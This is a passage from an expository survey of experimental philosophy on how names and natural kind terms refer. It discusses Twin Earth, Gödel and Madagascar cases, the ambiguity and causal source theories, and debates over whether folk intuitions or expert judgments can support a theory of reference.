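The ambiguity theory explains the same kind of variation without a blended rule. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) argue that natural kind terms sometimes have a causal-historical reading and sometimes a descriptive one, depending on the conversation. People usually don't notice the ambiguity because the two readings almost always agree. For example, "There is water in the Hoover Dam" is true on both readings, and a speaker can say it without having either in mind.

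Nichols and colleagues ran experiments that included an earlier version of the catoblepas story, in which the animal's gaze was deadly. They asked some questions about what the word refers to and others about whether sentences were true. Features of the context affected whether participants judged by description or by history, and some participants seemed to contradict themselves. Nichols and colleagues concluded that people switch easily between the two readings, and they allow that sometimes there may be no fact about which reading applies.

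The theory also explains much of what Devitt and Porter found with their own version of the story, because listeners tend to interpret an ambiguous sentence in whichever way makes it true. Participants who read that catoblepas were real animals could take the word causally and agree, while those who read that catoblepas did not exist could take it descriptively and agree.

The order of the sentences also affected people's answers. When "Catoblepas did not really exist" came first, 24 of 31 people called it true, but only 15 of 31 did when it came after the sentence about real animals. The difference is probably not due to chance, and it suggests that some people kept to the reading they had just used.

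But the participants showed no sign of knowing that the word had two readings. Another group of 40 people saw both claims together and could choose either or both. Only two chose both, and 85% rated their confidence at 7 or more out of 10. People who saw two good readings and picked one more or less at random should have been less confident. The hybrid theory has the same difficulty, since Devitt and Porter think it can explain the results only if there was no fact about which claim was true and participants decided for themselves.

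Devitt and Porter also think that a word is ambiguous only if people regularly use it in each of its meanings. English speakers regularly use "bank" both for a place that keeps money and for the side of a river. Devitt and Porter see no sign that people regularly use "water" in two ways, sometimes for whatever looks and behaves like water and sometimes for whatever shares its hidden structure. Participants who distinguish the two meanings in an experiment may be inventing the distinction on the spot. Devitt and Porter make an exception for chemists, who may well use "water" in one way at work and in another at home.

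Nichols and colleagues could reply that such regular patterns would be very hard to notice, because the two readings so rarely give different results. Devitt and Porter accept that a speaker may occasionally have neither reading in mind, but they don't accept that this is normal. So the dispute is partly about whether a word can have two meanings that its speakers rarely need to distinguish.

The hybrid theory has trouble explaining why people judge by description in one case and by history in another. Nichols and colleagues say they cannot see what single meaning would account for both. Devitt and Porter answer that when description and history conflict, people can judge by either one.

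### Is the liquid water in one sense only?

Tobia and colleagues let people say explicitly that a word applies in one sense but not in another. Knobe, Newman and a colleague had already found this pattern with concepts that have a value component, such as "artist".

In their first experiment, 600 online participants each read one story. Some read about a liquid exactly like water except in its chemical make-up, and others read similar stories about gold and tigers. For comparison, another group read about things that differed from the familiar kind in both hidden structure and appearance. Participants could say that the thing belonged to the kind, that it didn't, or that it did in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, was "not truly" a member. The table covers the 391 people who answered two comprehension questions correctly.

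| Story | In one sense yes, in another no | Belongs to the kind | Does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Looks like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Looks like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Does not look like gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Does not look like a tiger | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Does not look like water | 15% | 4% | 81% |

The two-sense answer was the most popular whenever the thing looked like a member of the kind, although only narrowly for tigers. Putnam's answer, that the look-alike is simply not water, got a quarter of the responses. However, between 15% and 25% of participants chose the two-sense answer even for things with neither the look nor the structure of the kind, so some people may just like qualified answers.

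The stories also suggested that answer. In each story about a look-alike, scientists report that it belongs to a different scientific category, but that the difference is "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". A reader who believed the scientists could infer that the liquid is water for most purposes but not for science. The comparison stories left this remark out, so the two groups differed in more than the thing's appearance.

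In a second version, 182 people rated the two halves of the answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For look-alikes, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which" the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the sense in which it ultimately does not. Both are slightly but significantly above the midpoint of 4. Averages like these could come from two groups who disagree, but a substantial number of people rated both statements above the midpoint, so they accepted two answers at once.

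### When the setting changes

Tobia and colleagues then tested whether the setting affects how people judge a single statement. They told 456 people about the same look-alikes, and some of these people also read a rule. In the scientific setting, a university department had to give students water for a practical test. In the legal setting, a town did not allow people to make home pools of water without approval. People agreed more that the liquid is water in the legal setting than in the scientific one, and the group that read no rule fell in between.

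Another experiment used salmon that had been genetically altered in a laboratory to grow all year round. This case is closer to real life than Twin Earth, and Devitt and Porter consider it the best evidence that people's use of such words varies with context. The participants were 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They were again more willing to call the fish salmon in the legal setting, a farmers' market, than in a science laboratory.

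Each participant read about only one setting, so the researchers could not observe anyone switching rules between settings. But Tobia and colleagues assigned people to the settings at random, so if the groups answered differently, some people would probably have answered differently in another setting. That would not happen if everyone had one fixed rule. The effect was small, with the setting explaining about 4% to 7% of the variation in answers across the three experiments. The salmon story also included the remark about scientific classification, from which participants may have inferred how they should answer in each setting.

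Tobia and colleagues think the results fit the ambiguity theory best. They compare "water" with "book", which can mean a paper object or the work printed in it. Words with several related meanings are called polysemous. But they accept that a hybrid theory might explain the effect of the setting. Orange juice is healthy because it has vitamins and unhealthy because it has sugar. People may care more about one or the other depending on the occasion, but that does not show that "healthy" has two meanings. Similarly, people might give chemical structure more weight in a laboratory than at a swimming pool.

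### The case against two readings

Haukioja and colleagues (2023) also tested the ambiguity theory directly, in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* They told 600 people about newly discovered samples that looked the same as a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and used three sets of questions to find out whether people counted the samples as members of the kind. The results did not confirm the theory's predictions and were consistent with the view that deep structure alone decides membership.

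Both teams asked people about look-alikes with a different hidden structure but got conflicting results, which suggests that the answers depend on how researchers word the story and the question. The 2023 result is stronger evidence about ambiguity than the popularity of a qualified answer in one format, because using several sets of questions guards against relying on a single phrase such as "there's a sense in which".

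But the result does not rule out every hybrid theory. On one such theory, something counts as water only if it both looks like water and has water's structure. The Twin Earth liquid would then not be water, just as on Putnam's theory. To tell the two theories apart, researchers also need to test a sample that has water's structure but doesn't look like water.

*Reports from Twin Earth* tested such samples. In one story, a planet has H2O that is greenish and stays solid up to about 800°C. The researchers concluded that samples must have the familiar observable properties to some extent to count as the substance, as a hybrid theory would predict. Devitt and Porter object that on Kripke and Putnam's view, a hidden nature causes a substance's familiar properties. If the green solid behaves so differently for no known reason, participants may suspect that it differs from water in some deeper way,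 despite its formula. They could then refuse to call it water even if they cared only about hidden nature.

*Fake gnus!* rejects the ambiguity theory for both names and kind words. It argues that the experiments do not support the theory and that the usual arguments against descriptivism work equally well against the ambiguity theory. Its subtitle echoes Kripke's complaint that positing an ambiguity is often a lazy way out of a philosophical problem.

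The usual arguments apply to "Peano," for example. If the name has a descriptive reading, on which it refers to whoever discovered the axioms, then someone who says "Peano discovered the axioms" cannot be wrong on that reading as long as one person discovered them. When she learns that Dedekind discovered them, she could say that she had been right in one sense, but people who learn such a thing normally admit a mistake.

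An ambiguity theorist can reply that people who know the full story tend to use the causal reading. But the theorist then needs examples in which speakers regularly use the descriptive reading. Judging by Devitt and Porot's tests of use, such examples are scarce for names.

*Fake gnus!* also cites a test that Kripke proposed in 1977. If a word has two meanings, as "bank" does, we would expect some languages to have a different word for each. If no language does, that is evidence for a single meaning. One could look for a language with one word for H2O and another for anything that looks and behaves like water. The test is weaker against Tobia and colleagues, because Kripke was discussing unrelated meanings, and related meanings, such as those of "book", could easily share a word in many languages.

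### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same people whether a familiar word such as "water" applies to two samples, one that looks like water but has a different structure and one that has the structure of water but looks different. Each person would judge both samples in a scientific setting and in a practical one, then answer the same questions again some weeks later. The stories should not mention the purposes for which these differences matter.

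| Explanation | Same question weeks later | Scientific and practical settings | The two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of people | Same answer | Same answer | Some accept only the look-alike, others only the sample with the right structure |
| Two readings | Same answer in the same setting | Answer changes | Structure decides in the laboratory, appearance in the practical setting |
| Blended rule | Same answer | Same answer, or a gradual shift | Neither clearly counts as water |
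| Guessing | No better than chance | No pattern | No pattern |

The delay matters because people may remember a recent answer and stick to it, as some of Devitt and Porter's participants seem to have done. Devitt and Porter suggest giving a sample the hidden nature of a familiar kind and explaining its odd look by its surroundings. Animals may work better than liquids in these stories because most people know that an animal's environment affects how it grows. A strange-looking tiger therefore need not seem to have a strange inner nature.

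The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are that a term has two readings and that people use one blended rule whose weights change with the setting. Both predict that a person's answers will shift. Tobia and colleagues suggest comparing the Twin Earth liquid with a man who is 5'11". He is a borderline case of being tall, but "tall" does not seem to have two separate tests for height. If people say that he is tall in one sense and not in another as readily as they say that the liquid is water in one sense and not in another, the qualified answer may just mean "sort of". If they reject that answer for the man but firmly accept it for the liquid, the case for two readings of "water" becomes much stronger.

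## What if a word's use shifts or mixes two things?

In the stories so far, people keep using a word the same way while someone discovers a hidden fact about the thing it stands for. But speakers can also start applying a word to something new without noticing, or use one name for two things they think are one. Experiments on these cases come closest to testing a continuity rule, because researchers ask what a word refers to after its use or its object has changed.

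### Evans's objection to Kripke

In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans objected that a name can move to a new bearer even when everyone means to keep the old one. His main example was "Madagascar", which, according to the history he relied on, referred to part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied it to the island. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and later speakers meant to use it as they had learned it. C1 therefore implies that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, but nobody believes that it does.

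*The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) points out that Polo never saw the island, and that Europeans only drew an island with that name on their maps until the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came across the real one around 1500. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) places the decisive shift in the 16th century. Evans's objection does not depend on these details, since he also imagined two babies swapped by mistake soon after their mothers named them. Everyone now calls one of them "Jack" only because a mother gave that name to the other.

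Ordinary speakers may not share Evans's verdict on the babies. In Haukioja and Toorman's stories about swapped names, most Western participants thought each name still referred to its original bearer.

*The Problem of Reference Change* (Noonan, 2020) describes Kripke's tentative explanation of the Madagascar example. Someone who mistakes the island for the place the sailors meant has the island in mind, so it is his speaker's referent. If a whole community makes this a habit, its members come to share an intention to call the island "Madagascar", and this overrides their intention to use the name as earlier speakers did. Michael Dummett thought that such exceptions would make the theory trivial. If a name keeps its referent only when speakers *succeed* in keeping it, he wrote, the claim is true "but hardly illuminating".

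Noonan asks why the reference of "Gödel" does not shift to Schmidt in the same way, since John also means to talk about whoever proved the theorem. Burgess answers that users of "Madagascar" had contact with the island, directly or through other people, while John has had none with Schmidt. Noonan thinks contact cannot be essential, because even Kripke allows people to introduce a name by description, as Le Verrier may have done with "Neptune". He thinks John refers to Gödel because John means to follow his community's usage. But a descriptivist can then say that John associates the name with the description "the man other people call 'Gödel'", although Kripke's complaint about circularity applies to this description too.

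### The causal source view

Evans concluded that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. According to the causal source view, a word refers to the main causal source of the information speakers now associate with it. Evans compared reference to seeing. A person sees the tree that causes her visual impression, even if some other tree matches the impression better. Similarly, John's belief about Gödel is false, but he has it because Gödel took credit for the proof, so the name refers to Gödel.

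Evans also imagined a young man nicknamed "Turnip" who leaves his village. Many years later, a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old people who remember Turnip mistake the hermit for him. At first the name still refers to the young man, and the old villagers would take back what they had said if they learned the truth. As they die, the rest of the village may be left with information that comes almost entirely from the hermit, in which case the name comes to refer to the hermit.

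The information we associate with one name can come from several people, so Evans needed to say which of them is the dominant source. He denied that this is just a matter of counting pieces of information. Suppose an impostor replaced Napoleon when Napoleon was an unknown officer, and the impostor then rose to power. We would say that Napoleon had once impersonated an officer, so the name refers to the impostor. If the impostor instead took over shortly before Waterloo, we would say that Napoleon did not fight there, so the name refers to the original man.

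Noonan objects that this test makes the view hard to distinguish from descriptivism. Evans decides which source is dominant by asking how speakers would react if they knew the facts. A descriptivist can use the same reactions to decide which descriptions matter most, and can include descriptions such as "the man these reports come from". The two theories will then always assign the same referent. If Noonan is right, experiments can support the causal source view against simple descriptivism but not against this more elaborate version.

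Michael Devitt developed a similar view in 1981, in which speakers tie a name more firmly to an object whenever they use the name because they perceive that object. If enough uses come from a new object, the reference moves. Michaelson objects that we would need to know how much weight to give old and new uses, a problem descriptivists also have with their weighted vote. He proposes instead that later events decide whether a use was a mistake or the start of a new practice. On this view, Dias's use of "Madagascar" introduced a name for the island because other people went on using it that way. He accepts that many readers will find it strange for a name's reference to depend on the future.

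In a 1982 book, Evans described three phases in how a name's reference changes. Suppose someone secretly replaces a person with a double. At first the name still refers to the original person. Later, when people have information from both, it refers to no one. It can become a name for the double only when almost all the information from the original person has disappeared, which may take a very long time.

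### Forty years on Twin Earth

Koch and Wiegmann (2022) were the first to test cases of this kind on ordinary speakers, in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*. They ran two online experiments, one on "water" and one on "salt", each with 200 native English speakers. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

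In the "water" story, a group from Earth arrives on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says, "There is water in the pond." Participants judged whether this is literally true or false. Half of them then read that the group settled there, drank the liquid, washed and cooked with it, and called it "water" for 40 years. The other half read that the group fell asleep on arrival and woke up 40 years later. In both versions, Mary then repeats her remark about the pond, and participants judged it again. In the "salt" story, Peter finds white crystals made of XYZ in a cave.

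In pilot studies, some people called a remark true just because the speaker believed it. The researchers therefore began with a short lesson on the difference between truth and belief, and on how to judge a remark by the language of its time. About a quarter of those who started did not pass it.

On Kripke's theory, Mary's remark is false both times. A descriptivist who thinks "water" means a clear, drinkable liquid should call it true both times. Only the causal source view predicts that some people will change their answer. The last column of the table shows what share of the people who called the first remark false then called the second one true.

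| Story | True on arrival | True 40 years later | Changed from false to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, in daily use | 16% | 40% | 32% |
| Water, settlers asleep | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Salt, in daily use | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Salt, settlers asleep | 12% | 16% | 9% |

People changed their answers much more often when the settlers had used the word, so the passing of time alone did not cause the change. But most people who had rejected the first remark also rejected the second. Koch and Wiegmann argue that this does not refute the causal source view, because settlers who grew up on Earth would still remember the water there. That is a fair reading of Evans, but his theory does not say when reference moves, so it is compatible with almost any percentage of people changing their answers.

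Koch and Wiegmann wanted to know whether the people who rejected both remarks were committed to Kripke's theory, so they repeated the "salt" story and asked 100 of these people a further question. Twenty-eight percent thought the remark would become true if people went on living there for much longer. Adding them to those who had already changed their answer, the researchers count 61% against Kripke's theory and 39% for it. This count apparently leaves out the people who accepted Peter's first remark, whose answers fit neither causal theory. Koch and Wiegmann call their evidence "certainly not decisive".

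The wording of the stories is another reason for caution. In the version with daily use, the narrator says that the settlers "keep using the word 'water' to refer to this liquid", so a participant could call the later remark true just because the narrator has told her what the word refers to. The version with the sleeping settlers has no such sentence. Participants also learned in the preliminary lesson that English words have changed their meanings over the centuries, with "salad" and "meat" as examples. Since everyone had the same lesson, it can't explain the difference between the two versions, but it may have made people readier to think that "water" had changed too.

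Participants also said what Mary or Peter refers to by the word. The share who chose only H2O or, for salt, only NaCl fell from about 45% on arrival to about 14% after 40 years of use. On arrival, though, between 26% and 39% inconsistently said that the remark was false but that the speaker was referring to XYZ or to both substances. Koch and Wiegmann suspect these people were thinking of speaker's reference, because the lesson had covered only truth.

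### One name for two ants

Evans thought a name has no referent as long as the information attached to it comes from two people. The philosopher Hartry Field had proposed in 1973 that a confused name can still refer *partially* to each of the things it covers. A sentence with such a name is true if it is true on every way of settling what the name refers to, false if it is false on every way, and otherwise neither true nor false.

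Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, tested this idea with a story about ants. Fred buys an ant colony from a shopkeeper who tells him each colony has only one big ant. Fred names the big ant in his colony "Charley", but the colony has two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. On Field's theory, "Charley is an ant" is true because both are ants, and "Charley weighs over 100 kg" is false because neither weighs that much. "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false when only Ant A is eating.

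Some other philosophers hold that a sentence about Charley is true if it is true of at least one of the ants. On a contextualist view, which ant Fred means depends on the occasion. If Ant A eats a grape and Ant B eats a raisin, Fred can truly say "Charley ate a grape" while watching Ant A and "Charley ate a raisin" while watching Ant B, but he would be wrong to conclude that Charley ate both. On stricter views, the name does not refer at all, and even "Charley is Charley" is not true.

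The researchers gave the story to 214 undergraduates at a public university in the United States and kept the 79% who recognised that Ant A and Ant B were different ants. Half of them judged the fifth sentence in the table and half judged the sixth.

| Sentence | True | False | Both | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charley is an ant | 82% | 4% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Charley is Charley | 76% | 1% | 9% | 9% | 4% |
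| Charley is an elephant | 1% | 87% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| Charley is Ant A | 16% | 4% | 23% | 26% | 31% |
| Charley is eating now (only Ant A is eating) | 21% | 1% | 33% | 19% | 27% |
| "Charley is eating", said by Fred while watching Ant A eat | 35% | 3% | 34% | 16% | 13% |

When asked directly, only 9% said that "Charley" refers to nothing, while 63% said that it refers to only one of the large ants and 28% that it refers to both. The strict theories matched only 9% to 12% of all answers. Field's theory matched 53%, but it succeeded only with sentences that are true of both ants or of neither, where the rival theories of partial or shifting reference predict the same answers. For sentences true of only one ant, 16% to 32% of answers matched Field's prediction. The contextualist view matched the most answers, 68%, partly because the researchers accepted either of two answers as correct on some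 questions. With a stricter method, it matched 57%.

The people who said that "Charley" refers to one ant may have been thinking of Fred's wish to name a single ant. Their other answers were fairly consistent with this. Only 17% of them said that "Charley is eating now" is both true and false, compared with 69% of those who thought the name refers to both ants.

Fred's confusion began with the description he used to introduce the name. Someone who saw Ant A every morning and Ant B every evening, and took them for one ant, would be more like the settlers on Twin Earth. Frost-Arnold and Beebe think their results may apply to such a case, but they did not test one.

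### Which liquid should go in the trough?

Neither simple rule fits these cases well. By D2, "Charley" has no referent because two ants fit the description, and by C1 it has none because Fred did not introduce the name for any particular ant, but nine in ten participants disagreed. A pure causal-historical rule wrongly traces "Madagascar" back to the mainland. A pure descriptive rule that counts any clear, drinkable liquid as water makes Mary's remark true as soon as she arrives, but more than 80% of participants rejected that.

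Kind words also raise a problem that names do not, because a kind word can cover two liquids, while a name is meant for one bearer. Suppose the villagers who promised in 1750 to keep their horse trough full of water had always drawn from both the lake of H2O and the spring of XYZ. If "water" partially refers to each liquid, then on Field's rule it is neither true nor false that a trough filled from either source is full of water. Yet the villagers would surely think they had kept their promise either way. The descriptive rule gives the sensible answer here, because both liquids fit what the villagers believe about water.

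Now suppose the village used only the lake in 1750 and moved to the spring afterwards. On the causal source view, "water" may eventually refer to XYZ when the villagers use it, but it doesn't follow that their old promise has changed too. Someone who uses this view as a continuity rule must also choose the date that fixes the promise's reference. If the promise keeps the reference the word had in 1750, the villagers must go back to the lake to fill the trough. If it follows the word's current reference, they can fill the trough from the spring.

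## Do ordinary judgments show how names refer?

Philosophers have usually tried to find out which theory of reference is true by thinking about a story and judging for themselves what a word in it refers to. Experimenters put the same stories to other people and got conflicting answers, so Machery and his colleagues concluded that the philosophers' method does not work. Their critics reject this conclusion, but some of their reasons are inconsistent with each other.

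### The argument from variation

Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009), in *Against Arguments from Reference*, call the philosophers' procedure the method of cases. According to this method, the correct theory of how names refer is the one that best fits competent speakers' judgments about what names refer to in real and imagined cases. The same four philosophers had run the 2004 study. When critics attacked their reasoning, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013), in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, explained more fully what they were claiming. Their argument comes down to seven steps:

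1. Philosophers support theories of reference with judgments about what words refer to in particular cases.
2. Judgments about the Gödel case vary between cultures and within them.
3. The other judgments that a full theory needs probably vary too.
4. Nobody has shown that some people's judgments about reference are more reliable than other people's.
5. Therefore, philosophers have no good reason to believe any particular theory of how names refer.
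6. Many arguments about other subjects start from a theory of reference.
7. Therefore, those arguments lose their support.

A debate about the mind illustrates step 6. Some philosophers, called eliminativists, argue that there are no beliefs or desires. They assume that "belief" refers to whatever fits the everyday account of what beliefs are and do, and they think the sciences of mind and brain suggest that nothing fits it. William Lycan replied that such words refer causally, so people could be wrong about much of the everyday account and still be talking about beliefs. The two sides could agree on all the science and still disagree about whether beliefs exist. Mallon and colleagues find similar arguments in debates about whether races exist and whether Einstein's revolution changed what "mass" refers to.

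Several critics thought Machery and colleagues were attacking Kripke's case against descriptivism. The group replies that it is attacking the method that Kripke and his opponents both use. If step 5 is right, both descriptivism and the causal-historical theory lose their support.

One can doubt step 2, because participants may have misunderstood the question or the stories may not measure reference. The critics also have replies that work even if judgments about reference do vary.

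### Did Kripke rely on a judgment?

Max Deutsch denied step 1 in 2009. As Ichikawa and colleagues summarise his point, Kripke's argument depends on the fact that "Gödel" refers to Gödel, not on everyone agreeing that it does, so it doesn't matter if some participants fail to recognise this fact. Hansen adds that Deutsch regards speakers' behaviour as data for psychology, not for a theory of how names refer.

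Machery and colleagues call this objection "clearly mistaken". They argue that the only evidence that "Gödel" would refer to Gödel in the story is the judgment that it would. If people's judgments differ, that evidence is weaker. They also quote Kripke's remark that something's being intuitive is "very heavy evidence" in its favour.

Deutsch can answer that Kripke supports his verdict about "Gödel" by comparing the name with "Peano" and "Columbus". This comparison might persuade someone who was unsure about Gödel, but only if they already judge that "Columbus" refers to Columbus. Kripke's argument therefore relies on judgments about real cases instead of a judgment about an invented one. That would help him if people agree more about the real cases, but the experimenters mostly tested invented ones.

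Kirk Ludwig has a slightly different objection. According to Hansen, he thinks that people who judge such cases are exercising their grasp of a concept, and that if their judgments vary, something must be interfering. The experiments on point of view give him some support, since Americans gave many more causal-historical answers when the question was clearer. But interference can also produce causal-historical answers. Many of Toorman and Haukioja's participants gave such answers about tools and games, where they are probably wrong. So Ludwig still needs a way to tell which judgments are free of interference.

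### How much depends on the Gödel case?

Ichikawa and colleagues accept that judgments about reference are evidence, but think that Machery and colleagues tested the wrong ones. Kripke's main argument against descriptivism concerns people who use a name but know too little to single anyone out, such as the man in the street who talks about Feynman, or someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator. The 2004 experiment didn't test any judgments about cases like these.

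On this reading, Kripke needs the Gödel case only for speakers who have a description that singles someone out. He already accepts that a few names, such as "Jack the Ripper", refer by description. If he is wrong about "Gödel", there are somewhat more such names than he thought, but the causal-historical theory could still be true of most names. John's position is also unusual, since he learned the name and the description together and has heard nothing else about Gödel. Devitt agrees that Kripke's argument depends little on the case, and he distrusts it more than Ichikawa and colleagues do because it is so fanciful.

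They also consider whether disagreement about Gödel should make us doubt the other judgments. They think it shouldn't, because nobody should give up the judgment that "Obama" refers to Obama just because people disagree about a tricky story. They think the judgments about "Cicero" and "Feynman" are more like the one about "Obama" than the disputed ones about Gödel.

Machery and colleagues have three answers. The first is that some real names, such as "Madagascar" and "King Arthur", seem to support descriptivism. They accept that a resourceful opponent can explain these cases too.

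Their second answer is that a descriptivist can say that "Cicero" refers to whoever fits the description that experts attach to the name. An ordinary speaker can then refer to Cicero without being able to describe him. Testing this theory requires a case in which the experts are wrong too, and the Gödel story can provide one. Ichikawa and colleagues themselves say that the Gödel and Peano cases are Kripke's only argument against the view that whenever a speaker has a description that singles somebody out, that description fixes the name's reference.

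The third answer is that refuting descriptivism does not establish any other theory. Kripke offered only a picture of reference. To turn it into a theory, someone has to say exactly what a naming ceremony picks out and when a name passes to a new bearer. Machery and colleagues argue that philosophers settle such details by judging further invented cases, and they cite Devitt's own book-length attempt as an example.

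The later experiments support this third answer. When researchers asked about the settlers on Twin Earth or the name "Charley", people gave conflicting answers about the kinds of detail that a full theory has to settle. But on this answer, too, "Feynman" is a counterexample to simple descriptivism. A philosopher who only needs to know that people can refer to someone they can't describe can still rely on Kripke.

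Philosophers also disagree about how far step 3 extends beyond reference. Joshua Knobe argues that judgments first found in one culture tend to appear in very different ones. Machery and Stich reply in *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, published on Daily Nous, that he relies on a selective sample of studies.

### Are experts better judges?

Devitt denies step 4. He thinks a judgment about reference is a quick opinion that depends on what a person already believes about language. Machery (2012), in *Expertise and Intuitions about Reference*, compares Devitt's view with how we treat X-rays. We trust a radiologist who says that a shadow is a tumour, even if laypeople would disagree. If judgments about reference are similar, variation among students gives philosophers no reason to doubt their own judgments. Devitt allows that ordinary people are likely to be right about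 simple cases, and he doesn't claim that philosophers are *very* expert.

One of his critics, Machery, doubts that philosophers' theories of reference are any better than laypeople's vague ideas. Philosophers can't answer him by pointing out that their theories fit their own judgments, since he is asking whether those judgments are reliable. Many linguists also think that a speaker's judgments about language come straight from her knowledge of the language, not from any theory she holds. If they are right, philosophers' judgments have no advantage over laypeople's.

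Training also does not always produce expertise. Machery and colleagues cite research finding that experience improves the judgments of meteorologists but not those of people who select staff or give lie-detector tests. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, but a philosopher who judges that "Gödel" refers to the thief gets no such feedback.

Hansen describes two studies that tested linguists' judgments about grammar. Culbertson and Gross (2009) asked people to rate the acceptability of 73 sentences from a linguistics textbook. The participants had a doctorate in linguistics, some training in syntax, some training in another part of cognitive science, or none of these. People in the first three groups agreed with one another equally well, and those with no training agreed less. Culbertson and Gross think that people need a little familiarity with the task and that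 further expertise adds nothing. However, they measured agreement, which doesn't show that the judgments were correct.

Sprouse and colleagues (2013) checked linguists' published judgments against those of 936 people. They took 150 pairs of sentences from a leading journal, each with an unacceptable sentence and a better one. The participants' ratings matched the linguists' judgments about 95% of the time. If experts and ordinary people agreed this closely about reference, experts would have no special authority, but ordinary judgments would be fairly trustworthy. Hansen also takes the study to show that researchers should test many names before drawing conclusions, not just "Gödel" and "Tsu Ch'ung Chih".

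Machery gave the story of Tsu Ch'ung Chih to people with advanced training to test their judgments about reference. Hansen reports how many of them gave the causal-historical answer.

| Participants | Causal-historical answers |
|---|---|
| Philosophers of language and semanticists | 86% |
| People with doctorates in other subjects | 77% |
| Discourse analysts, historical linguists and sociolinguists | 69% |

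The group of language experts that included philosophers of language gave the causal-historical answer more often than the non-experts did, and the group that included sociolinguists gave it less often. The difference between the two expert groups was statistically significant. Machery concludes that expertise about language does not improve judgments about reference. He suspects that each group's training influences its answers, since philosophers of language have usually read Kripke, while sociolinguists pay attention to the descriptions that people associate with words.

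Devitt could reply that sociolinguists are not experts on reference, and that the specialists in the relevant field agreed more than anyone else. But we would expect 86% agreement among people who have studied the same book, whether or not the book is right. The results for people without this training are more useful to Kripke. In 2004, about 55% of the Rutgers students gave the causal-historical answer to the same story, well below the 77% of people with doctorates in unrelated subjects. Perhaps the people with doctorates read more carefully, or answered less often from Ivy's point of view. Neither explanation requires them to know anything special about names.

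Devitt relies partly on experts, but in *Whither Experimental Semantics?* (2012) he also proposes that experiments should mainly test how people use words and pay less attention to their opinions about reference. Ichikawa and colleagues use an example from grammar to show why the two can differ. Someone who has read a bad style guide may object to the sentence "Whenever someone came into Bill's shop, he greeted them with a smile", although English speakers say such things all the time. If people in Scotland and New Jersey gave different verdicts on this sentence, that alone would not show that they speak different dialects.

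Machery and colleagues reply that Devitt has granted their main point, because he too wants philosophers to stop relying on the method of cases. They also doubt that he can avoid judgments about reference. They say his method relies on judgments about what other people think, and that to know what someone thinks, we usually have to know whom she is thinking about.

This second reply has less force against the production tests that Devitt later ran with Porot, in which people wrote about Tsu Ch'ung Chih in their own words. The researchers had to decide which man each answer was about, but the participants did not have to judge any question about reference. Nearly all of them wrote about the thief. Evidence of this kind could support a theory of names even if opinions vary, so the argument from variation shows only that opinions about a few invented cases are not enough to support one.

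### What makes a theory of reference true?

Philosophers who agree about the data can still disagree about whether it matters, because they disagree about what a theory of reference is supposed to describe. In *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, Cohnitz and Haukioja distinguish two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what determines whom "Gödel" refers to when John uses it, which descriptivists and followers of Kripke answer differently. The second is why one of their theories, rather than the other, is true of John's names.

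*Meta-internalism* is the view that a speaker's own psychological states determine which theory of reference is true of her words, and *meta-externalism* is the view that they do not. Cohnitz and Haukioja defend a moderate form of meta-internalism, which they develop in their book *Foundations for Metasemantics* (2025) by tracing reference back to the dispositions of individual language users.

A meta-internalist can accept the causal-historical theory. Suppose John says that Gödel was a genius, learns about the theft, and takes the remark back. He is disposed to treat the name's history as determining whom he was talking about. According to meta-internalism, dispositions like this make the causal-historical theory true of his names. If he were disposed to insist that his remark had been true all along, because he had meant whoever proved the theorem, descriptivism would be true of his names.

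Ichikawa and colleagues propose an experiment to measure this disposition. They imagine a speaker whose only belief about Aristotle is that he wrote *The Republic*, which Plato wrote. She finds a logical mistake in the book and says that Aristotle made a mistake there. On either theory, she will stop saying this once she learns who wrote the book. But if she uses names as descriptivists claim, she will maintain that her earlier sentence was literally true, whereas if she uses them as Kripke claims, she will withdraw it. The researchers suggest comparing how often people in different countries actually withdraw such statements.

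Cohnitz and Haukioja build partly on objections that Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss raised in 2007. Some philosophers had claimed that chemistry determines whether "water" works as Putnam says or refers by description. Häggqvist and Wikforss found it unclear how chemical facts nobody knew could give a word one kind of meaning rather than another. They also pointed out that, on this view, a speaker before the 18th century could not have known what kind of word she was using. And if such facts determine what kind of word "water" is, it is hard to see why anyone's judgments about Twin Earth should be evidence about it.

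Meta-internalists can let chemistry matter without accepting these consequences. Cohnitz and Haukioja describe a speaker who is disposed to use "water" for the underlying substance if her samples share one, and otherwise for whatever plays the role of water. Her dispositions then determine what "water" refers to, given the chemical facts about her samples. If the villagers had such dispositions and had always drawn from both the lake of H2O and the spring of XYZ, "water" would refer to both liquids, and they could keep their promise with either.

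Devitt thinks that reference is a relation between words and the world, and that a theory should explain this relation. Nobody expects ordinary people to be authorities on physics or biology, so he finds it puzzling that philosophers treat them as authorities on reference. Cappelen and Deutsch also give speakers a smaller role, arguing in *Reference Without Deference* that people can share what they mean by a word without deferring to experts or to their community.

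According to meta-internalism, people's dispositions determine which theory of reference is true of the names they use, so surveys matter a great deal as one way to learn about those dispositions. If most Hong Kong students are disposed to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, then descriptivism is true of the name when they use it. But their survey answers may not match their dispositions. Cohnitz and Haukioja hold that reference depends on how people spontaneously choose and interpret words in conversation. What people say about this is only evidence of it, and the opinions they form on reflection are worse evidence.

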